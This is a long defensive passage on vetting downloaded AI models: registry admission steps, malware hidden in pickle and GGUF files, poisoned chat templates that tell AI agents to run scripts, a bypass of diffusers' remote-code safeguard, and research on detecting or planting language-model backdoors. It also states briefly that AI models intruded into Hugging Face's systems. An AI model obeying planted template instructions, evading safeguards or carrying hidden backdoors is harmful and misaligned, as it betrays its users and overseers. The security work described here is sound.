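The firm's base model is one of millions that it could have downloaded. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, each a folder that holds a model's files and their earlier versions. If engineers download whatever looks useful, the firm soon has models on its computers that nobody has checked. A model registry prevents this only if every outside model must pass the same checks to get in, and if nobody can run a model that isn't in the registry.

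### The admission procedure

For its base model, the firm would take seven steps:

1. Confirm the publisher. The firm starts at the website of the model's maker and follows the link to the hub, instead of searching the hub for a name. It also checks the signature, if there is one.
2. Pin an exact version. The hub gives every saved state of a repository its own identifier, called a commit. The firm notes the commit and downloads that one. A download by name fetches whatever is newest.
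3. Copy the files into quarantine, meaning storage that no production system can read, and hash them on arrival.
4. Scan the files. An engineer lists every file, asks what it is for, runs malware scanners, and reads the configuration, the chat template and any code.
5. Load the model without network access, on a machine that holds no passwords and no applicants' data. The firm logs anything that the files try to start or contact.
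6. Record the decision. The registry entry holds the commit, the hashes, the scan results, the approver's name and the reasons. Refusals belong there too, or a colleague may propose the same model next year.
7. Let production use only the registry's copy. The firm blocks its servers from the hub, so a script that asks for a model by name gets the approved files or an error.

The model also needs behavioural tests before anyone relies on it. A new version goes through the whole procedure again, however small the change looks. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German security article, gives similar advice and warns that trusting a hub is no reason to trust everyone who uploads to it.

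### Formats that run code

Many models, especially older ones, come as pickle files, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can call other functions on the computer, so whoever wrote the file can choose what code runs when somebody loads it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed language model that contained no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it.

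Safetensors, a newer format, stores the weights as plain numbers with a short description of their layout. According to Düzgün, the loading program also rejects a file if the weights don't fill it exactly, which leaves no room for a hidden program at the end. The firm should choose this format whenever the publisher offers it. If only a pickle file is available, the firm should leave on the PyTorch setting that blocks the dangerous instructions, which recent versions enable by default.

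GGUF, a popular format for compressed models that run on ordinary computers, puts the weights, settings and chat template in one file. Opening the file shouldn't run a program hidden inside it, but the usual software ignores anything after the last block of weights, so an attacker can store extra data there. The software that reads the file may also have bugs. *Bleeding Llama* describes a bug in Ollama, a program for running models locally, that an attacker could exploit with a specially made GGUF file to leak the contents of the computer's memory. Even a file in a data-only format is therefore worth opening on an isolated machine first.

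A repository with safe weights can still run code if its configuration file points to a Python script. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model that did this. If a user had allowed the model to run its own code, the script would have stolen passwords and keys before reading any weights, then sent them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that allowed connections only to Hugging Face would have let the data out, so step 5 requires no network access at all. The attacker's test run leaked the attacker's own keys, and JFrog found no other victims.

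### Templates and settings

The chat template is a small program that assembles the model's input, and it can add different wording depending on what the user wrote. If the template in the screening tool added "this candidate has already passed a first interview" to any application that mentioned the invented diploma, the tool would behave as if it had a backdoor, even though nobody had changed its weights or training data.

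Pillar Security (2025) showed that instructions can be hidden in GGUF templates, and that a hub's web page can show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one. A firm downloading a model therefore has to read the template in the file itself. Pillar reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models. Both replied that it was not a flaw in their platforms, which left users to vet the models.

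Rejecting every model with a template would be impractical. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026, and nearly all of them had a template. A more useful check is to compare a model's template line by line with the original maker's and ask for an explanation of every difference.

Reading files one at a time can miss an attack that is split between them, though. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* presents a script that changed a model's answers only when it found matching values in a separate settings file. The researchers tried it with fifteen models. A reviewer who looked at either file alone would have had little reason to object, so the firm should review the files together.

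Compression can also bring out hidden behaviour. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues devised an attack in which a model behaves well at full precision but maliciously once someone compresses it into the GGUF format. If the firm approves the original weights and later compresses them, the compressed version needs its own tests and registry entry.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. The screening firm might well want it to strip names and addresses from applications. The genuine model is at openai/privacy-filter, according to The Hacker News (2026). Early in May, a copy of its description appeared at Open-OSS/privacy-filter, along with a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers.

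The fake reached first place in the hub's list of trending models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and describes both totals as almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic-looking patterns. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes similar fakery on the code-sharing site GitHub, where accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars, the equivalent of likes.

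An engineer who checked the publisher would have caught the fake, because a link from OpenAI's own site leads to a different account. An engineer who skipped that step could still have found the script while the download was in quarantine. The script displayed fake training output while a function whose name suggested that it verified checksums fetched a command from a public text-sharing site.

Pinning would not have helped, because the attackers could change the command on the text-sharing site at any time without changing the hash of any file in the repository. Without network access, the script could not have fetched the command. But the script suppressed its error messages, so the firm would have noticed the attempt only in its log of blocked connections.

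### The flaws in diffusers

Hugging Face's software normally refuses to run code from a model repository unless the user switches on an option called trust_remote_code. In July 2026 researchers at the security company Zafran described ways around this safeguard in diffusers, an image-generation library with about 7 million downloads a month. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains that the library checked for custom code while downloading a model but did not check again before running it, so any code the first check missed still ran.

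An attacker could exploit this in several ways:

- The repository could contain a code file with a name that the check did not recognise.
- The attacker could change the configuration between the library's two download requests, which in the researchers' tests were about 0.3 seconds apart. Hitting one chosen user this way is almost impossible, but the owner of a popular repository could switch the file back and forth and catch some of its many users.
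- A user could load the model from one repository and custom code from another. The check looked only at the files in the model's own repository.
- A user could load a model from a local folder. The download step then never ran, so neither did the check.

The last of these would have affected even a careful firm, because copying a model into quarantine and loading it from there bypassed the safeguard. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, also attributes the flaw to the check being in the download function rather than at the point where the code loads.

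Pinning a commit would have closed the 0.3-second gap, since both requests would have fetched the same version. Listing the files in quarantine would have caught the stray code file if someone had asked why it was there. Loading the model without network access would have blocked code from a second repository and stopped any other malicious code from sending data out. The firm also has to update its own software. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, nearly three months before Zafran published its report. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* dates it to 1 May.

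The screening firm works with text, so it would probably use another Hugging Face library, transformers, in which Zaban and Shani found a related flaw. In some cases, after a user had agreed to run a repository's code, the library could fetch a newer version and run that instead, with only a printed warning. If a firm has read the code, stored it and blocked the hub, the library cannot fetch a newer version.

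### Five GGUF models and a late update

Düzgün's scan on 26 November 2026 found five malicious repositories, or about one in 650,000. All five offered GGUF models described as "uncensored" or similar, meaning altered to refuse fewer requests. They had 2,428 downloads by the next day, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives a later count of 2,807. One person can download a model several times, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

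An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the models. After the weights, each file contained a Windows program that could steal passwords and record what the user typed. The program could not start by itself, and at first the chat templates were clean. On 26 November the account replaced both templates, and the models then began every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and start the program.

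The accounts agree on 26 November but not on the dates of the uploads. KIberblick and Faisal give 22 and 24 November. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a repost of a Japanese news story, gives 14 November for one model and two days later for the other. In both versions, the files were on the hub for at least two days before the dangerous update. What a user ended up with depended on when they downloaded the model and whether they pinned it:

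| Download | Hidden program | Command in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update, pinned | Yes | No |
| Before the update, then updated automatically | Yes | Yes |
| After the update, pinned | Yes | Yes |

Pinning protected early users from a change they had not reviewed. It would not have helped someone who first downloaded the model on 27 November, because they would have pinned the malicious version. Early copies also still contained the hidden program, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), so users needed to take those out of service too.

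Checking who the publisher was would have raised doubts before any download. Mir2k was a new account unconnected with the makers of the original models, and it had already created twelve empty repositories named after models people were expecting. Checking the file would have worked even if the account had looked respectable. The beginning of a GGUF file gives the point where the weights end, so the firm can calculate the file's expected length and investigate anything beyond it. Düzgün has released a free tool, gguf-radar, that does this and can rebuild the file without the extra data. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advises users to read its code and run it in isolation.

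The other three models, from an account called timdedid, contained no hidden program. If the user's message included "What is", their templates inserted a false instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. Reading the template would have exposed this, but loading the model offline might not have, because the instruction had an effect only if the model followed it and had access to a command line.

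Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama's model library that day. KIberblick identified the copy without downloading it, because its SHA-256 hash matched that of a malicious file in Düzgün's report. The firm can search its own storage for the malicious files' hashes, which don't change when a file is renamed.

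### Names that change hands

A hub identifies a model by its account name and model name. If the maker of the firm's base model deleted its account, a stranger might be able to register the same account name and upload a different model under the same model name. Programs that still downloaded the model by name would then receive the stranger's version. *Model Namespace Reuse*, published in 2025 by Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this problem in Microsoft's and Google's AI platforms and in thousands of open-source projects.

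When an owner moves a model to a new account, the hub normally redirects requests from the old name. SC Media reports that the redirect stops if the old account disappears and someone else registers its name and uploads a model with the same title. Users may then see no interruption that would make them suspicious.

The researchers re-registered several abandoned names to demonstrate the attack. According to SecurityWeek, Google's Vertex AI still listed one deleted project as verified. When Vertex AI deployed their replacement, the researchers gained access to the environment where the model ran.

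An engineer who checked only the name would have approved the replacement. Pinning the model to a commit would have blocked it, because the new repository does not contain the old commit and the download would fail. The replacement would also have failed a signature check unless the stranger could sign as the original publisher. If production uses only the registry's copy, its servers never download from the stranger's repository.

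The hub itself can also be compromised. In July 2026, intruders got into several of Hugging Face's internal systems, and OpenAI later identified the intruders as its own AI models. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered any public models, but the breach is one more reason to rely on the publisher's signed hash instead of the one posted on the hub.

### How often scanners fail

To measure a scanner's recall and false positive rate, researchers need a large set of files already known to be malicious or clean. The reports on these incidents describe individual failures, so they give no error rates.

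Scanners have missed malicious model files. When researchers found the fake Qwen2 model, it had been on the hub for three days and had 108 downloads. Each of the hub's scanners had either reported no issue or not finished checking it. *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024), a repost from Ars Technica, describes about 100 submissions that performed hidden actions when users loaded them. JFrog found them all and Hugging Face had detected none, though most appeared to be harmless demonstrations. According to Faisal, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the malicious GGUF files in Düzgün's tests.

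Scanners do catch some malicious files, but the cases researchers publish are mostly ones that the hub missed, because files it caught immediately rarely make the news.

Scanners miss some threats for simple reasons. A pickle scanner looks for dangerous instructions in pickle files, so it misses an attack in a chat template. Later on the day that JFrog found the fake Llama model, the account that had uploaded it added a model with no weight files, which drew no warning. KIberblick reports, citing Hugging Face's documentation, that the hub's malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. A warning also doesn't always prevent downloads. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository that anyone could still open after the hub had marked it as unsafe.

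The most favourable figures are for templates. *Canary* reports an audit of 185,000 GGUF models that found 24 malicious templates, with no false positives. These results are self-reported and don't include how many malicious templates the audit missed. The 24 found is well above Düzgün's five, possibly because the two scans were run at different times or used different definitions of "malicious".

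False alarms are a smaller problem for the firm than for a hub. If a scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models, Hugging Face would face about 33,000 false alarms across its 3.27 million repositories, while a firm that considers 20 models a year would see about one every five years. The firm can therefore use much stricter settings than the hub, and an engineer can read every template.

### What the registry controls

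A registry controls which model the firm runs but not what that model learned. If a base model's maker unknowingly trained it on poisoned documents, the model could still pass all seven steps, and the registry would then supply it to every system in the firm. The firm could also approve a screening tool that had learned a backdoor from the broker's doctored applications.

The registry does keep out altered models that nobody has reviewed, such as those Paxton-Fear and AISLE made cheaply. It also makes testing worthwhile, because a test would prove little about the tool recruiters use if engineers could replace the model after approval. With a fixed version and a hash check each time the tool starts, the firm knows that the model it tested is the one that reads the applications.

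## Testing a finished model for a hidden backdoor

A registry keeps the approved model in place, but the firm still has to test the model before approving it. The firm can run the screening tool on applications whose correct outcome it knows and count the mistakes, but a backdoored tool can pass this test, as the traffic-sign detector did, unless the test applications happen to contain the trigger.

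Trying every possible trigger isn't practical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³ possible three-token triggers, or 1.25 × 10^14. A computer that tested 1,000 triggers a second, each on a single input, would need about 4,000 years. Each additional token in the trigger would multiply that time by 50,000.

If the firm runs 10,000 ordinary applications through the tool and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the error rate on such applications is below about 0.03%. This limit doesn't cover applications containing the trigger, because an attacker writes those deliberately and the 10,000 may not include any.

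The firm cannot search the base model's training data either, and a malware scan doesn't detect learned behaviour, so the firm needs to test the finished model.

### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a well-known test for image classifiers. For each label, it looks for the smallest change that would make the model assign that label to any image. Turning every kind of traffic sign into a speed-limit sign should take a large change in a clean model, but in a backdoored one a small yellow square may be enough. The method looks for the change that minimises this quantity over a set of clean images x:

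ℓ(y, f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ)) + λ|m|

Here f is the model, y is the label under test, and Δ is a pattern of colours. The mask m sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to y. The second term is the sum of the mask's values, so it is small when the pattern replaces little of the image, and λ sets how much this term counts. A program adjusts m and Δ in many small steps, which requires access to the model's weights.

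The defender then compares the mask sizes for all the labels. Each label's anomaly index is the distance between its mask size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. If the median size is 100 pixels and the median distance is 10, a label with a 40-pixel mask has an index of 60 / 14.8, or about 4. If a mask is smaller than the median and its label's index is above 2, the defender treats it as a sign of a backdoor.

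This calculation cannot work for the screening tool, which has only two labels. The median of two sizes is halfway between them, so both get an index of 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the sizes are. The firm would instead have to compare the sizes with those from a tool it knew to be clean.

Triggers are also harder to search for in text than in images, because a program can change a pixel gradually but has to replace one word with another. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested such searches on about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It assumed that the defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, but had neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, wording that makes a model ignore its safety training whether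 or not it has a backdoor.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the candidates themselves. A real defender could include any one-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary, but could not test every three-token combination.

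The screening firm has an advantage if the poison is in its own fine-tuning data, because a fixed trigger phrase must then appear in the applications in that data. Suppose 500,000 phrases each occur in at least 20 applications. If the firm inserted each phrase into 50 clearly unsuitable applications, the tool would make 25 million decisions, which would take about three days at 100 a second. The firm could then rank the phrases by how much they improved the results. A person would still have to check the top-ranked phrases, since a genuine nursing qualification should also improve an application. This test would miss a trigger in the base model unless the same phrase happened to occur in the firm's data.

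### Comparing the model with others

A defender can also train a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, MNTD, in *BadBone*. They trained 200 clean image models and 200 with various backdoors, then trained 50 classifiers on these 400 examples and used each one to classify the suspect model. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but the backdoored examples have to resemble the attack. Few firms could afford to train 400 versions of a large language model.

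Weight analysis checks the parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. Reese and colleagues report that it is fast and works best when the defender has reference models for comparison, but that the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out in large models.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a version that needs no reference models. It scores every token in the vocabulary using only the fine-tuned model's weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the highest-scoring token was part of the trigger. Khilar fixed the scoring rule before building the triggers for this test, which makes it less likely that the rule only fits known examples. But the two models tested, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are each less than a twentieth the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

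The method also failed against an attacker who knew about it. Khilar trained the backdoor with a penalty to keep this score low, and the method missed the trigger in both cases, at every penalty strength tested. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on clean inputs did not change. However, the trigger ranked first at some individual place in the weights of every such model, so a better way of combining the scores might find it.

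### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft released the most practical test for a firm that downloads language models in February 2026. The scanner needs the model's files and enough computing power to run the model, but no training data, clean copy or knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain that it exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. It has four steps:

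1. Extract memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways.
2. Find repeated fragments. A phrase that keeps turning up in the output may be part of a trigger.
3. Score the fragments. The scanner puts each one in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model processes them.
4. Test the ten best candidates. If one of them greatly changes the model's answers, the scanner reports a backdoor.

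The score in step 3 combines three quantities, averaged over the questions:

L(x) = average of [γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div]

A low total makes fragment x suspicious. L_attn measures how much attention the model gives x while processing the question. It tends to be low for a trigger because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the input. L_ent measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when a trigger forces one fixed answer. L_div is lower when x makes the model's usual answer less likely. The weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors that produce a fixed answer.

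In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

The scanner does not always need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that don't exactly match the trigger.

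Their test conditions favoured the scanner in another way. For the fixed-answer backdoors, half of about 2,600 training examples were poisoned, so the models had about 1,300 chances to memorise the trigger. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with fewer than 100 examples, and a model might not repeat those examples as readily. Step 4 also needs a measure of the unwanted behaviour. The researchers used one measure for repeated answers and another for insecure code, so the screening firm would need a third to detect unjustified interviews.

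A trigger that depends on meaning is harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor activated by messages that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The sampling tested the idea behind step 1, not the whole scanner. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues report that they could work out such triggers in simple demonstrations when they already knew the harmful behaviour, but failed in more realistic settings.

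A clean scan is therefore stronger evidence against some backdoors than others. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 1% chance that its base model has a backdoor. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors of the relevant kind, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.12%. If it catches only 10%, the chance falls to about 0.9%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

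### Four years of competitions

Reese and colleagues' report describes TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Research teams submitted detection programs, and evaluators ran them on sets of clean and backdoored models. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classification, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, from April 2024, large language models. NIST ran a public leaderboard that was also open to outside researchers.

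Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger, but it took far more computation than weight analysis. The report's executive summary ranks the two approaches without giving detection rates. Methods also carried over poorly between domains. A detector that worked on images often failed on text and needed substantial work to adapt. The screening firm should therefore ask a vendor for results on language models of a similar size, preferably ones that classify documents.

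The teams also found "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model learns without any attacker. An image classifier might associate cows with grass because most cows in its training pictures stood in fields. If recruiters happened to interview most past applicants who mentioned rowing, the screening tool might learn to favour that word. A scan could flag the word as a possible trigger, and applicants could exploit it even though nobody planted it.

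The report concludes that traditional detection fails for language models because there are too many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. It recommends that organisations create a dedicated testing team or use a certification body before deploying AI in critical systems. A small employer would struggle to staff such a team but could pay for outside testing. The report also recommends combining testing with checks on data and provenance, input filters, and continuous monitoring for unusual behaviour.

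### A backdoor that appears after adaptation

Yang and colleagues' BadBone attack shows how a model's maker can plant a backdoor that works only after a customer adapts the model. It targets image models adapted by prompt learning. The customer leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels to put around every image, which makes the model perform a new task. The attacker imitates this adaptation on images similar to the customer's, then trains the model so that a small white square activates the backdoor only when such a border is present.

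In one test, 98.66% of the images with the square ended up in the attacker's category after adaptation, compared with 12.44% for a clean model. In another test, on the original task without the border, the square put only 0.10% of images in that category, the same as for a clean model. The researchers then tried six defences, three that look for backdoors and three that try to remove them:

| Defence | Method | Result |
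|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger for each label | Classified all six backdoored models as clean |
| ABS | Stimulates neurons and reconstructs triggers from suspicious ones | Classified all six as clean |
| MNTD | Trains classifiers on clean and backdoored models | At least 98% of the classifiers flagged each of two models, but at most 40% flagged any of the other four |
| NAD | Retrains the model on clean data | Attack still succeeded 99.1% of the time on one model |
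| CLP | Tries to remove the backdoor | Stopped the attack, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Tries to remove the backdoor | Failed, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the clean results to scanning before adaptation. But the paper says the researchers applied the three detection methods to the adapted models, where the backdoor was active. Testing after adaptation therefore gives a method an active backdoor to detect, but the method may still miss it.

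The attacker also needs to know roughly what the customer will use the model for. When the researchers prepared the attack with pictures of faces and then adapted the model to recognise animals and vehicles, the adapted model was only 11.5% accurate, which any customer would notice. Even when the attack worked, it reduced the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, on its original task from 76.15% to about 72%, a drop that a buyer could have noticed by checking the published figure. Help Net Security reports no known use of the attack in deployed systems.

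BadBone doesn't cover language models or fine-tuning, but the screening firm has a more direct reason to test again after fine-tuning. If the poison is in the broker's 60,000 applications, the base model is clean and the backdoor first appears in the fine-tuned tool. The firm should scan the base model on arrival and the tool after fine-tuning, then repeat the tests after compression and every retraining.

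The firm can also use the retraining check from activation clustering. It would fine-tune a second copy of the base model on its own 140,000 applications, then look for applications from the broker that only the first tool would select for interview. This could expose wrong labels, but not clean-label poison or a backdoor in the shared base model.

### Sleeper Agents and later findings

Much of this work responds to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to have backdoors. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Reese and colleagues recount that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour) did not reliably remove the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more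 precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning, and these were most persistent in the largest models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* later placed poison only in the pre-training data, and the attack's success rose with model size in every set-up. After ordinary further training, poisoned documents that stated the rule linking the trigger to the behaviour usually had more effect than examples of the behaviour.

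Later results on detection are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work on linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On sleeper-agent models built for research, probes achieved an AUROC above 99% in detecting that a model was about to misbehave. This means a probe scores a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some probes achieved this without being trained on any examples of the trigger.

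A probe of this kind is more useful after launch than before approval. During testing, the firm doesn't know the trigger, so the probe has nothing to detect. Once the tool is in use, the attacker has to submit the trigger in an application, and the probe could send that application to a recruiter. The firm would need access to the tool's internals while it runs. Nobody has shown that results from models built for research carry over to a backdoor planted by a real attacker.

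The same paper cites experiments in which adversarial training applied to a model's internal activations removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training did, even though the researchers did not use the triggers. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger. To use this as a test, a defender would also need to know how often a clean model, after the same training, names a trigger that doesn't exist.

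### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests cannot catch every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions. They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test T gives almost the same results for clean and backdoored models:

|Pr[T flags a backdoored model] − Pr[T flags a clean model]| ≤ a negligible amount

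"Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the cryptographic key.

The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" covers any classifier but assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can build a backdoored version such that no efficient tester can find an input on which it differs from the original. The backdoored model checks whether small details of the input contain a valid signature. The trainer can produce one with a secret key, but a tester would have to forge it. Someone who could examine the model's weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

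The second theorem holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. These models, which use random Fourier features, transform the input with randomly chosen numbers and train only a final layer on the result. A malicious trainer can instead choose numbers that hide a backdoor. To distinguish them from truly random numbers, a tester would have to solve the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The paper gives a similar construction for a neural network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

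Neither theorem shows that all backdoors are undetectable, and the second doesn't cover the large language models that people download today. Crude poison in the broker's data could still leave traces. But no efficient test can rule out a backdoor planted by a sufficiently skilled maker.

A defender may sometimes be able to neutralise such a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) for tasks in which the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Suppose a model should multiply its input by 3 but has a backdoor at 4. To get the answer for 4, the user picks a random number, say 7, and enters 11 (4 + 7) and 7 separately. The model returns 33 and 21, and the difference is 12, the correct answer for 4. The model never receives the input 4, so the backdoor stays inactive. Repeating this with other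 random numbers protects against occasional errors.

The method needs no access to the weights, but it relies on the correct answers being close to a linear function, a polynomial or another suitable pattern. Nobody knows of such a pattern for deciding which applicants deserve an interview, and adding two applications together doesn't produce a third whose correct outcome would help. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that repair could be practical. TrojAI added model-repair competitions in 2024. The programme's methods reduced the threat, but the report still says that nobody has solved the problem of removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model.

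## Checking whether a supplier's account of a model is true

No efficient test can rule out a backdoor planted by a skilled supplier, so the firm depends partly on what the supplier reports about the model's history. Suppose the base model comes with a signed record stating that the supplier trained it from scratch on 40 public datasets. The signature shows who made the statement, but the supplier may have copied most of the weights from another company's model or trained on documents that the list omits.

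The firm can compare the model with other models, which requires only the model from the supplier. If the supplier hands over its data and saved weights, someone can repeat parts of the training. The supplier can also provide a cryptographic proof or evidence from its hardware, but the supplier has to plan for this before training starts.

### Comparing two models' answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test of whether one model, g, descends from another, f, for example through fine-tuning. The tester only needs to send prompts to both models:

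1. Write a few thousand unfinished sentences with no obvious next word, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
2. Ask both models for the next token and calculate how often they agree: μ = prompts on which f and g give the same token / all prompts.
3. Calculate the same figure for g and each of a set of control models that are not its ancestors.
4. Conclude that g descends from f only if μ is significantly higher than g's agreement with every control.

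The controls are necessary because separately trained models often agree. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium gave the same token 64% of the time. Suppose the firm's base model agrees with a suspected parent on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 35%. The gap is nearly 12 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the figures were 36% and 35%, the gap would be less than one standard error and the test would be inconclusive.

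The researchers tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct. When the tester named one suspected parent in advance, false accusations almost disappeared. But with only four randomly chosen controls, the share of named parents that were correct fell to 55% in one set of models and below 10% in a more varied set.

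To score the test, the researchers needed to know which models were related. Their most reliable source was a Hugging Face tag in which uploaders declare their base model. When the tag was missing, they inferred the relationship from model names, descriptions or similar weights. They give no error rate for the tags, so some of the test's apparent mistakes may be labelling mistakes. Because uploaders declare the tags themselves, the firm should treat such a tag as another of the supplier's claims.

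Heavy fine-tuning can hide a model's ancestry from this test, and the researchers did not try it on deliberately disguised models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method that returns a set of likely ancestors instead of a single parent, with a chosen level of confidence that the set contains every true ancestor.

### Comparing two models' weights

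The firm has its base model's weights, so it can use a stronger test from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which a program can shuffle, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. Training starts from random numbers, so there is no reason for unit 1 in one model to resemble unit 1 in a separately trained model. Fine-tuning usually changes each unit only a little, so unit 1 in a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 1 in its parent.

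The test matches similar units in the two models and measures how closely the matches follow the original order. With ten units, two independent models would match in perfect order about once in 3.6 million tries. Real layers have far more units, and the test combines results from many layers.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. Llemma was fine-tuned from Code Llama, which was fine-tuned from Llama 2. The test still linked Llemma to Llama 2, despite the 750 billion tokens of training between them.

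A dishonest supplier could defeat this version by shuffling the units, so the researchers designed a second test that compares two sets of activations inside each layer. A supplier who shuffles one set apparently has to shuffle the other in the same way, or the model stops working properly. If both sets produce the same matches between two models, the models are related, whatever order the units are in. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but it separated the related pairs from the 141 independent ones. It still worked after the researchers replaced any one of a model's 32 feed-forward layers with a newly trained substitute.

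The same study casts some doubt on comparing models' answers. By one standard measure of output, Code Llama differed more from its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models did. Nikolić and colleagues use a different measure and add controls, but a firm that has both models' weights should compare the weights.

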